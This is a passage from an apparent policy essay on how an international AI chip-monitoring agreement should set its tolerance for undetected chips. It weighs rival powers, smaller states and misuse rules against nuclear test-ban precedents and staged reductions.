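A rival power has the least reason to object to a high tolerance. It mainly fears a sudden advance by the other side, which a frontier-based tolerance addresses. It would want the calculation to include the route to such an advance that needs the fewest chips, which may start from stolen weights and need only a few thousand. It would also weigh the risk that, under a lower tolerance, inspectors in its data centres would learn about military projects and commercial secrets. If a rival thought it could win a lasting lead, it might refuse monitoring altogether, whatever the tolerance.

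Closer inspection may not make rivals trust each other more, either. SIPRI describes an experiment in which students supervised two workers who produced the same amount, but could watch only one of them closely. When the supervisors then chose whom to watch more closely, nearly all of their choices showed more trust in the worker they had been unable to watch, presumably because the other might have worked only when observed. An experiment on students is weak evidence about governments, but the result fits SIPRI's broader point that suspicious governments tend to read any evidence, even evidence of compliance, as confirming their suspicion. If a low tolerance produced many false alarms, these governments would have plenty of evidence to misread.

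The objection is much stronger for smaller states. A country with no frontier developers is not in the race, and its government may worry far more about an engineered disease or an attack on its hospitals than about who trains the next leading model. It still has an interest in frontier limits if more capable systems would endanger everyone, but a treaty that did not cover small-scale misuse would do little about its most immediate fear.

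Such a country may sign anyway, but its signature would be weak evidence that it consented freely. Buchanan and Keohane point out that weak democracies hardly join the World Trade Organization voluntarily, since staying out would do them so much harm. They add that the organisation would undermine its claim to legitimacy if it said it brought the benefits of trade to every member while its policies consistently excluded the weaker ones. A chip agreement would be open to the same charge if it promised safety for all but used a tolerance that the United States and China had chosen to suit their own rivalry.

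Legitimacy also depends on who holds the evidence. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, from the same 1985 study, reports that many states were unhappy with verification by satellites and other equipment that only a few powers could afford, and would have preferred an international system. Other states would have similar grounds to complain if American and Chinese intelligence agencies did most of the searching for hidden chips and kept the results to themselves.

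Losing these states would weaken control of the frontier, so the last premise of the objection holds here. Daley notes that a real agreement would depend on other countries that host chips and cloud services. Smugglers also route shipments through third countries. A government that saw no benefit in the agreement might stay in it but check warehouses and export papers less carefully.

However, a lower tolerance could also lose the support of some of the same governments, because it would ask more of them. Brazil had given up its pursuit of nuclear weapons, but in 2004 it hid large parts of an enrichment plant from IAEA inspectors behind walls and coverings to protect its technology. Brazil and the agency agreed on access later that year, according to Kuperman and colleagues. Countries with young AI industries might resist similarly if inspectors wanted to see every small cluster.

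Legislators have to approve a treaty and then keep funding it. In the American Senate, approval takes two-thirds of those voting, so a determined minority can block a treaty by persuading a few doubters. An official could defend a tolerance of 20,000 chips by explaining how many chips a dangerous training run needs and how inspectors would find them. An official who claimed that inspectors could find 100 hidden chips would struggle to explain how. But a frontier-based tolerance would be harder to defend on small violations. Senators who remembered Secretary Baker's standard would want to know what happens when 500 chips disappear, and they would probably not be satisfied to hear that nothing does.

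The public will mostly learn about the tolerance from headlines. The *Wall Street Journal* headlined its 1994 report "IAEA Says Its Plutonium Threshold For Making Nuclear Bombs Is Too High", and a story about 20,000 missing AI chips would have as little room to explain the difference between a planning goal and a permission. The regime's choice of which statistics to publish would affect how often such stories appeared. Hendrycks and colleagues would measure success by the number of high-end chips whose location is unknown. If a regime with a tolerance in the thousands adopted this measure, it would have to report failure every year.

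People can still support an agreement that they expect others to break. In a poll just after the 1980 American election, which SIPRI cites, 90 percent favoured continuing arms talks with the Soviet Union, and about half of those thought the Soviets would probably not keep their side of the bargain. But the respondents were judging a possibility, not an attack that had already happened. After a real attack, investigators might well find that the group had rented its chips, or had used so few that no inventory could have caught them. That finding would clear the inspectors, but it might come months after the public had made up its mind.

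### An openly narrow mandate

Supporters of a frontier-based tolerance can answer that an inspectorate that never promised to catch misuse breaks no promise by missing it. It would state from the beginning that its job is to find projects large enough to advance the frontier, and that other bodies are responsible for misuse.

Buchanan and Keohane's idea of "duty dumping" offers some support for this. Duty dumping is the error of assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources to fulfil it and nobody else is doing so. Critics may then condemn the institution for neglecting a task that nobody had good grounds to give it. The case against blaming a chip inspectorate for small-scale misuse is stronger, because the inspectorate would not have been given the task of addressing it and would lack the means to do so.

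The governments that create the inspectorate have a duty to protect their citizens, even if they give that one agency a narrow mandate. They can honestly tell people that someone else is responsible for misuse only if that is true, and at the end of 2026 it is only partly true. American rules for screening DNA orders, for instance, do not cover people who buy DNA with their own money. If governments point to defences that do not exist, they will have broken a promise to the public, even if the inspectorate has not.

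The IAEA's experience suggests that the regime must make only the narrow promise. The agency's relaxed standard accurately reflected what its instruments could do, but it kept the public goal of detecting one bomb's worth of material, and critics have cited the gap ever since. A chip agreement should commit to one detection level, and politicians should not promote the treaty as a way to catch terrorists. They will be tempted to, because a cap on the frontier would also hold back misuse for a while, but that benefit would come from the cap and not from inspectors finding small groups.

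Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to justify their most important policies in public, give outsiders the information to challenge them, and be able to change their goals in response. Besides stating its tolerance clearly, a regime would therefore have to publish the calculation behind it, the date of the next review and the inspectors' results. Complete openness could encourage cheating because, as SIPRI acknowledges, some uncertainty about what inspectors can see helps to deter it. But Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator on SALT II, suspected that the Soviets underestimated American monitoring and that telling them more would have worried them more. It would be sensible to publish the goal and the record while keeping alarm levels and search methods confidential.

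A mandate of this kind should satisfy a rival power if the number is updated as technology changes, because it promises what the rival most needs. It could satisfy many legislators if the agreement also required an inquiry into every discrepancy and regular public reports on small violations and their importance, as the Senate requested in 1992. It gives officials something true to tell the public after an attack, though the public might not listen.

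Smaller states could accept that the inspectors had been honest and had kept their promises, and still reasonably ask what they gained by opening their data centres and policing their ports. Lowering the tolerance would not address this objection, since inspectors would still miss the eight chips. These states would need the agreement to make attacks on them less likely or less damaging, and they would have the leverage to ask for this because the frontier powers need their cooperation to keep track of chips.

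## Designs that combine a high tolerance with rules on misuse

Smaller states could ask for that protection in the text of the agreement, and negotiators have at least four ways to respond. They could leave misuse out of the law, forbid it without promising to detect it, cover it in a separate agreement, or start with a high tolerance and lower it in stages. Each approach has a precedent in nuclear arms control, mostly in the long effort to ban nuclear tests, where negotiators also had to decide what to do about small violations that their instruments might miss.

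### Forbidding only what inspectors can verify

In 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to police a complete nuclear test ban. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, an American history from 1985, they designed a network of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships. They expected the network, with on-site inspections, to identify explosions as small as 1 to 5 kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. New American data soon indicated that the smallest explosion seismologists could tell from an earthquake was about twice as large as they had thought. Calculations also showed that a country could weaken the signal a hundredfold or more by setting off its bomb in a huge underground cavity.

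Inspectors would therefore have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the two governments could not agree how often. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering two or three visits a year, and President Kennedy eventually came down to seven. Daley points out that no technical expert had produced either number. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but apparently neither leader felt secure enough at home to propose it. The two sides also disagreed widely about how many automatic stations to install and what inspectors could do on site.

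So they left out underground tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor with its own equipment. This narrower treaty required no inspections. The talks on it took ten days, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, calls the treaty a significant public health success because it ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests. But the treaty also made underground tests routine, which helped both sides develop new weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. Public pressure for a complete ban faded once the fallout had stopped, and according to the National Academies there was little serious effort to achieve one for 14 years.

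A chip agreement on this model would raise the legal limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100-equivalents to about 10,000, the smallest site a search would probably find. It would be cheap to run, and inspectors could meet its commitments. But at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would take about 28 hours to pass 10²⁴ operations, the level above which their draft bans training. A state could lawfully keep several such clusters unmonitored, and an employee who knew about one would have no violation to report.

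The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was popular partly because it ended the harm people feared most, which was fallout. A chip agreement limited to what inspectors can verify would cover large training runs, which mainly worry the frontier powers, but leave out the small-scale misuse that worries everyone else. Smaller states would therefore have little reason to cooperate. The agreement could also reduce the pressure to deal with misuse later, as the 1963 treaty reduced the pressure for a full test ban.

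### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. According to a diary entry quoted in Timerbaev's *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), the US military wanted 600 kilotons, Henry Kissinger objected that this was too high, and the Americans decided to open with 200. Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* describes a similar split within the American delegation in Moscow, where the Defense Department wanted a higher number than the State Department. The two countries' leaders settled the figure at their summit.

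Supporters of a complete ban complained that the 150-kiloton limit, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, was "so high as to be meaningless". Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, disagrees. Between 1972 and 1976 the Soviet Union carried out at least 24 tests reported to be above the limit, and the United States at least 13. A high limit can still stop something that states are doing, and a frontier-based tolerance would need to do the same.

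According to the National Academies' history, the negotiators set a high limit to eliminate all verification problems, but the problems moved to the new limit. Weapons laboratories wanted to test as close to 150 kilotons as they could, and seismic estimates of yield were uncertain by a factor of two. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* explains that a legal test of 150 kilotons would occasionally look like 300. Accusations of Soviet cheating leaked to newspaper columnists, and scientists could not refute them because the same data fitted a yield above or below the limit. The dispute lasted years before American officials accepted that British seismologists, whose estimates were lower, had the better method.

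The same would happen with a limit of 10,000 chips. If inspectors could estimate a building's chip count only to within a factor of two, a lawful site with 8,000 chips might look like an illegal one with 16,000.

The two governments had foreseen part of the difficulty. They recorded an understanding that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. They gave this understanding to the Senate as part of the public record, which makes it a close precedent for a published tolerance. It did not prevent the accusations, but it covered only accidental breaches, and the exchange of geological data that would have narrowed the uncertainty was not due to begin until ratification, which came only in 1990.

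### Forbidding more than inspectors can find

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. Its monitoring network, with 307 of a planned 337 stations and laboratories certified, can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, according to a 6 February statement by the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026). That is about 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield. The treaty also provides for other ways to investigate smaller explosions, but nobody can use them until it enters into force. It cannot do so until 44 named states ratify it, and nine have not. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, reports that it is still not in force, although 179 countries have ratified it.

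A dispute this year shows what can happen when such a ban covers tests below its detection limit. On 6 February an American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. The official also accused China of muffling its explosions in underground cavities (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests. On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) said that its sensors had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart, far below 500 tonnes, and that these data could not establish the cause. The Norwegian seismologists at NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute a test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of one.

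The main drawback of this design is that it can lead to accusations nobody can settle. These can do real damage, because a government that wants to leave an agreement can cite a violation that the other side cannot disprove. Yet because the test ban was complete, neither Washington nor Beijing argued that a small test would have been acceptable. Beijing denied the charge and urged Washington to recommit to the moratorium that the nuclear powers observe. Under the 1974 limit alone, a test of a few hundred tonnes would have been legal.

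The gap also matters less if small violations achieve little. Liang cites a 2012 report by the National Academies of Sciences, which found that nuclear explosions under 100 tonnes could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, while explosions between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could help improve weapon designs. What hidden chips can do also depends on how many there are. A few dozen could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but 3,000 could improve a stolen one.

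An agreement on chips could reduce the harm done by unprovable accusations if challenge inspections were available from the first day. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for them, but they need approval from an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China and decides on them by consensus. That wording seems to let either country block an inspection of its own sites. A right to refuse is less damaging than it sounds. By the late 1970s, American negotiators had concluded that a country that had cheated would never let inspectors in anyway, and that other countries would treat its refusal as evidence of cheating.

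The parties would also need somewhere to talk privately. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) draws this lesson from the INF missile treaty, which collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations. It argues that states should raise concerns early and in confidence, because their positions become fixed once a dispute is public.

### The arithmetic behind 16 chips

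By limiting unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, Scher and colleagues also knowingly forbid more than inspectors can be sure of finding. They give four main reasons for the number:

- Sixteen chips are too slow to reach the banned level of training in a practical time.
- Together with limits on research, the number is plausibly low enough to stop AI from advancing.
- Very few individuals own that many, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident.
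- A still lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

The calculation behind the claim about speed is simple. An H100 can perform about 1,978 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, twice its 16-bit rate. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of this capacity:

16 × 1.978 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At that rate, 10²² operations take 7.3 days and 10²⁴ take two years, matching the paper's figures. With 16-bit arithmetic, both would take twice as long. The table adds two more levels and a cluster four times as large.

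| Level of training | 16 H100s | 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations: monitoring begins | 7.3 days | 1.8 days |
| 10²³: ban on further training of older models | 73 days | 18 days |
| 10²⁴: ban on training new models | 2 years | 6 months |
| 5 × 10²⁶: about the size of the largest runs of 2025 | 1,000 years | 250 years |

The second row is a weak point in the draft. It treats any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training and bans it above 10²³ operations, because people already have the weights of many capable models. But an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could reach that level in about ten weeks, so the draft relies on people obeying the law on post-training. To stretch that time to two years, it would have to limit unmonitored clusters to one or two chips.

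Based on the last row, one could raise the opposite objection, that a 16-chip limit is needlessly strict. If the largest training runs so far have not caused a catastrophe, a limit that puts them centuries out of reach may seem excessive. For such a run to take 50 years, allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, the limit would be about 64 chips with 16-bit arithmetic, or 32 with 8-bit arithmetic.

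Scher and colleagues would answer that the limit has to keep people from reaching 10²⁴ operations. They set that ban well below the largest training runs because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will get more capability from each operation. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, they note, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch will fall just as fast, from the equivalent of 16 chips today to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. This is their main reason for wanting limits on research as well.

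The choice between 16 and 64 chips matters less than either side suggests. Suppose someone with 16 chips wants to match the largest training runs of 2025, and algorithms improve threefold a year. The quickest plan is to wait about six years and four months for better algorithms, then train for eleven months. With 64 chips, they would finish about 15 months sooner. If limits on research stopped algorithms from improving, either cluster would take centuries. Sixteen H100s also have only enough memory for full training of a model with about 80 billion parameters, which is much smaller than today's leading open models.

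A limit of 64 chips would spare more universities and small companies from registering their machines. The burden of registering is modest, though, because the draft would let them move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as many cloud customers already do. A higher limit would not make searches much more successful, since 65 chips are about as hard to find as 17. The best argument for a limit of 16 is that a cluster of 64 chips could break the ban on further training of older models in under three weeks.

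None of these calculations concerns misuse. A group with eight chips would be within the law even under this strict draft. To forbid small-scale misuse, an agreement would have to regulate what people do, however many chips they use. Each state could promise to make it a crime to steal model weights or to use AI in preparing a biological attack, and to investigate when another government passes on evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model for this, and the United States passed a law in 1998 to apply it to private companies and citizens.

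Such promises would be easy to make and would make clear that the tolerance does not permit misuse. They would also help police in different countries work together. But much of this conduct is already criminal in many countries, and the attackers rarely care about the law. A smaller state would be only slightly better protected from attack, though it would get better cooperation from other countries if one happened.

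### Giving misuse its own agreement

Nuclear governance treats diversion by states separately from theft. IAEA safeguards check whether a government is diverting material from its own civil programme. Guards, fences and background checks protect that material from terrorists and criminals, and this protection has its own treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material.

The numbers can differ as well. The US Department of Energy bases its planning on 4 kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8, and Moore attributes this to different assumptions about the adversary. The owner of a site can also meet a stricter number more easily, because it controls the building, employs the staff and can count whenever it likes, while international inspectors have to negotiate for access and budget. In an agreement on chips, inspectors could aim to detect losses of 20,000 chips while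 cloud companies had to report a single missing server to their own governments. The two thresholds would be compatible because they would be meant to stop different people.

The nuclear precedent gives less reason to expect a strong companion treaty. The treaty that made safeguards compulsory for most countries took effect in 1970. The physical protection convention followed in 1987 and mainly covered material in international transport. An amendment extending it to material in domestic use and storage did not take effect until 2016. Each state is still responsible for securing its own material. The IAEA gives advice and sends expert teams when a government invites them, but it has no power to inspect guards and fences as it inspects plutonium accounts.

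A weak convention may be tolerable for plutonium, because a government has good reason to protect its own stock even if no treaty requires it. The incentives are worse for AI misuse. A company that publishes the weights of a capable model gains customers and prestige, while the victims of an attack may live in another country. A DNA supplier that skips screening saves money, and any resulting outbreak may begin on the other side of the world. An agreement on misuse would therefore have to be stronger than the physical protection convention to achieve as much.

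The rules on misuse could draw on controls that already exist in part. Member states could require SL3 security for the weights of frontier models, minimum safeguards for models offered as a service, tests before a developer publishes weights, and screening by every supplier of synthetic DNA. Richer members could help pay for disease monitoring and software support in poorer ones.

Several of these duties are easier to check than a small group's chips. An inspectorate could place disguised test orders with all 200 or so companies that make gene-length DNA. At $70 to $210 an order, four orders a year from each company would cost between $56,000 and $168,000, plus staff. A supplier that let half of all dangerous orders through would have only a 6 percent chance of passing all four tests:

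0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06

Checks on weight security would be more intrusive. A state's own use of AI for hacking would almost certainly stay outside the agreement. Rules on publishing weights would be the hardest to negotiate, because Chinese developers make the best open models, which are popular abroad.

The 1974 talks show that a separate agreement can both rescue a negotiation and delay it. Moscow wanted to keep using nuclear explosives to dig canals and put out oil-well fires. The negotiators were stuck because any such explosion could double as a weapons test. With the summit approaching, Ifft and two colleagues, drawn from both delegations, agreed to recommend a separate treaty. It classified explosions by place so that nobody had to judge their purpose. Those at declared weapons sites counted as weapons tests and all others as peaceful.

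Negotiators on AI could borrow this method, because intent is just as hard to observe in a data centre. One agreement could cover any undeclared cluster above a certain size, whatever its owner used it for. A second could cover theft of model weights, commercial services, published models and DNA suppliers. A state that ran a cyber campaign on 30,000 hidden chips would violate the first agreement, and inspectors would not have to prove what the chips were for.

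The delay came from tying the two treaties together. President Nixon signed the limit on weapons tests in July 1974. President Ford signed its companion, which covered peaceful explosions, in May 1976, but decided not to risk a Senate debate during an election campaign. Both countries observed the 150-kiloton limit anyway, but without the verification measures that everyone considered essential. The treaties took effect in December 1990. Ifft thinks the companion was almost irrelevant by then, since both countries had lost interest in large peaceful explosions.

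Leaving the agreements unconnected would be worse for smaller states. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, smaller states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers promised in return to share peaceful technology and to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race. By 1975 many members complained that the nuclear powers had made no serious effort to end nuclear tests, and some considered this a breach of the treaty. But they had already accepted inspections and had little left to bargain with. A promise to negotiate about misuse later would put today's smaller states in the same position.

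The two AI agreements could instead advance together in steps. For example, members could open more of their data centres to inspectors each year as the frontier powers made that year's payments for defences and brought their own DNA suppliers under the rules. If the payments stopped, the extra access would stop too. Inspections would proceed more slowly in some countries, though probably few of those countries have many chips. The United States and China could begin inspecting each other immediately, because their bargain does not depend on the payments.

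Of the four designs, this one offers smaller states the clearest benefit. It is also the most expensive, because it needs a second inspectorate and regular funding, and it requires rules on open models that some governments will resist. If the companion agreement ended up as weak as the physical protection convention, politicians could still cite it whenever someone asked about misuse, but the public would be little safer.

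### Lowering the tolerance in stages

Governments could also begin with a tolerance that inspectors can meet and lower it as tracking improves. President Eisenhower's administration proposed a similar approach to nuclear tests in 1960. Its draft treaty would have banned underground tests that produced tremors above magnitude 4.75. The planned network could verify this ban with an average of about 20 inspections a year. American and Soviet scientists would have worked together on ways to lower the threshold. At Soviet insistence, Eisenhower accepted a temporary moratorium on smaller tests during this research, to begin after the two sides had signed the treaty and agreed on inspections and research.

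They never tried the plan. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that was to settle the remaining details collapsed. The Kennedy administration revived the plan in 1961 with a three-year moratorium, but those talks ended that August when the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It then carried out 30 atmospheric tests in 60 days.

Supporters of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty hoped to lower its threshold step by step until it disappeared. Critics predicted that a threshold, once written into a treaty, would be hard to remove, and the parties never did lower it. When von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine wrote about stricter limits in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (1987), the threshold was still 150 kilotons and the Reagan administration was rejecting a complete ban. The parties stopped testing in the early 1990s through separate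 national moratoriums, and the 1996 ban came out of new negotiations.

Scher and colleagues suggest a much faster timetable as an alternative to their main plan. States would register and centralise all data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones after that. Intelligence agencies would have time to improve their searches before the harder stages, but owners of smaller sites would have warning and could use it to hide their chips. Their timetable lowers the legal limit in stages. Negotiators could avoid much of the problem by applying the strict legal limit and the duty to register from the first day, and lowering in stages only the size of loss that inspectors commit to detecting.

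How quickly they could lower that figure depends partly on how soon the old chips without paperwork wear out. Scher and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at only a few years, but a hidden chip may run until it breaks. The table starts with a million chips, Koopmanschap and Barten's guess at how many a thorough investigation would leave untraced, and assumes a quarter of those remaining fail each year. It compares the number left with a tolerance that starts at 20,000 chips and has to fall as algorithmic progress reduces the computing needed to break a fixed cap on AI capability. The failure rate and the slower rate of algorithmic progress are invented.

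| Years after the start | Untraced old chips still working | Tolerance needed if computing needs fall 3-fold a year | Tolerance needed if they fall 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 560,000 | 2,200 | 8,900 |
| 4 | 320,000 | 250 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 180,000 | 27 | 1,800 |

In both cases the tolerance has to fall faster than the old chips disappear. Most untraced chips are probably in ordinary businesses, and the numbers are not evidence that anyone has gathered them into a secret cluster. But inspectors would still have to trace old chips through sales records, amnesties or offers to buy them, rather than wait for them to go out of use. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, even tracing would probably fail, because within four years inspectors would be looking for sites of a few hundred chips.

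Better detection may not come quickly either. The scientists of 1958 expected to identify explosions of 1 to 5 kilotons, and after nearly seven decades of research the test-ban network's limit is half a kiloton. In September the American nuclear security agency set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Chip tracking could improve faster, because much of it depends on records and on features that manufacturers can build into new chips. The search for hidden buildings is more like seismology, and steady progress in it is not guaranteed.

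A timetable fixed in advance is therefore risky. If it required inspectors to detect losses of 1,000 chips by a certain year and they could not, the agreement would have a goal that inspectors could not meet, as the IAEA has had with plutonium. It would be safer to lower the official detection goal only after trials in which teams from several countries hid their own chips and inspectors found them reliably. The number of chips that could break the cap would be published separately. If that number fell below the smallest loss inspectors could find, members would know that they needed other measures, such as tighter limits on research or a halt to chip production.

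Someone also needs the authority to change the cluster limit. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could lower the legal limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Executive Council's approval. Since the United States and China would each have a veto, either could keep an outdated limit in place by doing nothing. A staged tolerance would work better with the opposite default, where a reduction justified by inspectors' performance in a trial would take effect automatically unless both powers voted to stop it. The two governments might resist giving up that control, and an automatic rule would also commit them to paying for the extra inspection.

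Lowering the tolerance in stages partly answers the complaint that a high tolerance is permanent, and it gives critics a date and a test by which to judge the regime. Rival powers would probably value staging most, because it keeps the agreement relevant to the frontier. It does much less to prevent misuse, since even an optimistic schedule would not lower the tolerance to eight chips. Controls on misuse are also weakest in the early stages, so a smaller state that accepted a staged tolerance would have reason to want the payments and screening rules to begin in the first year.
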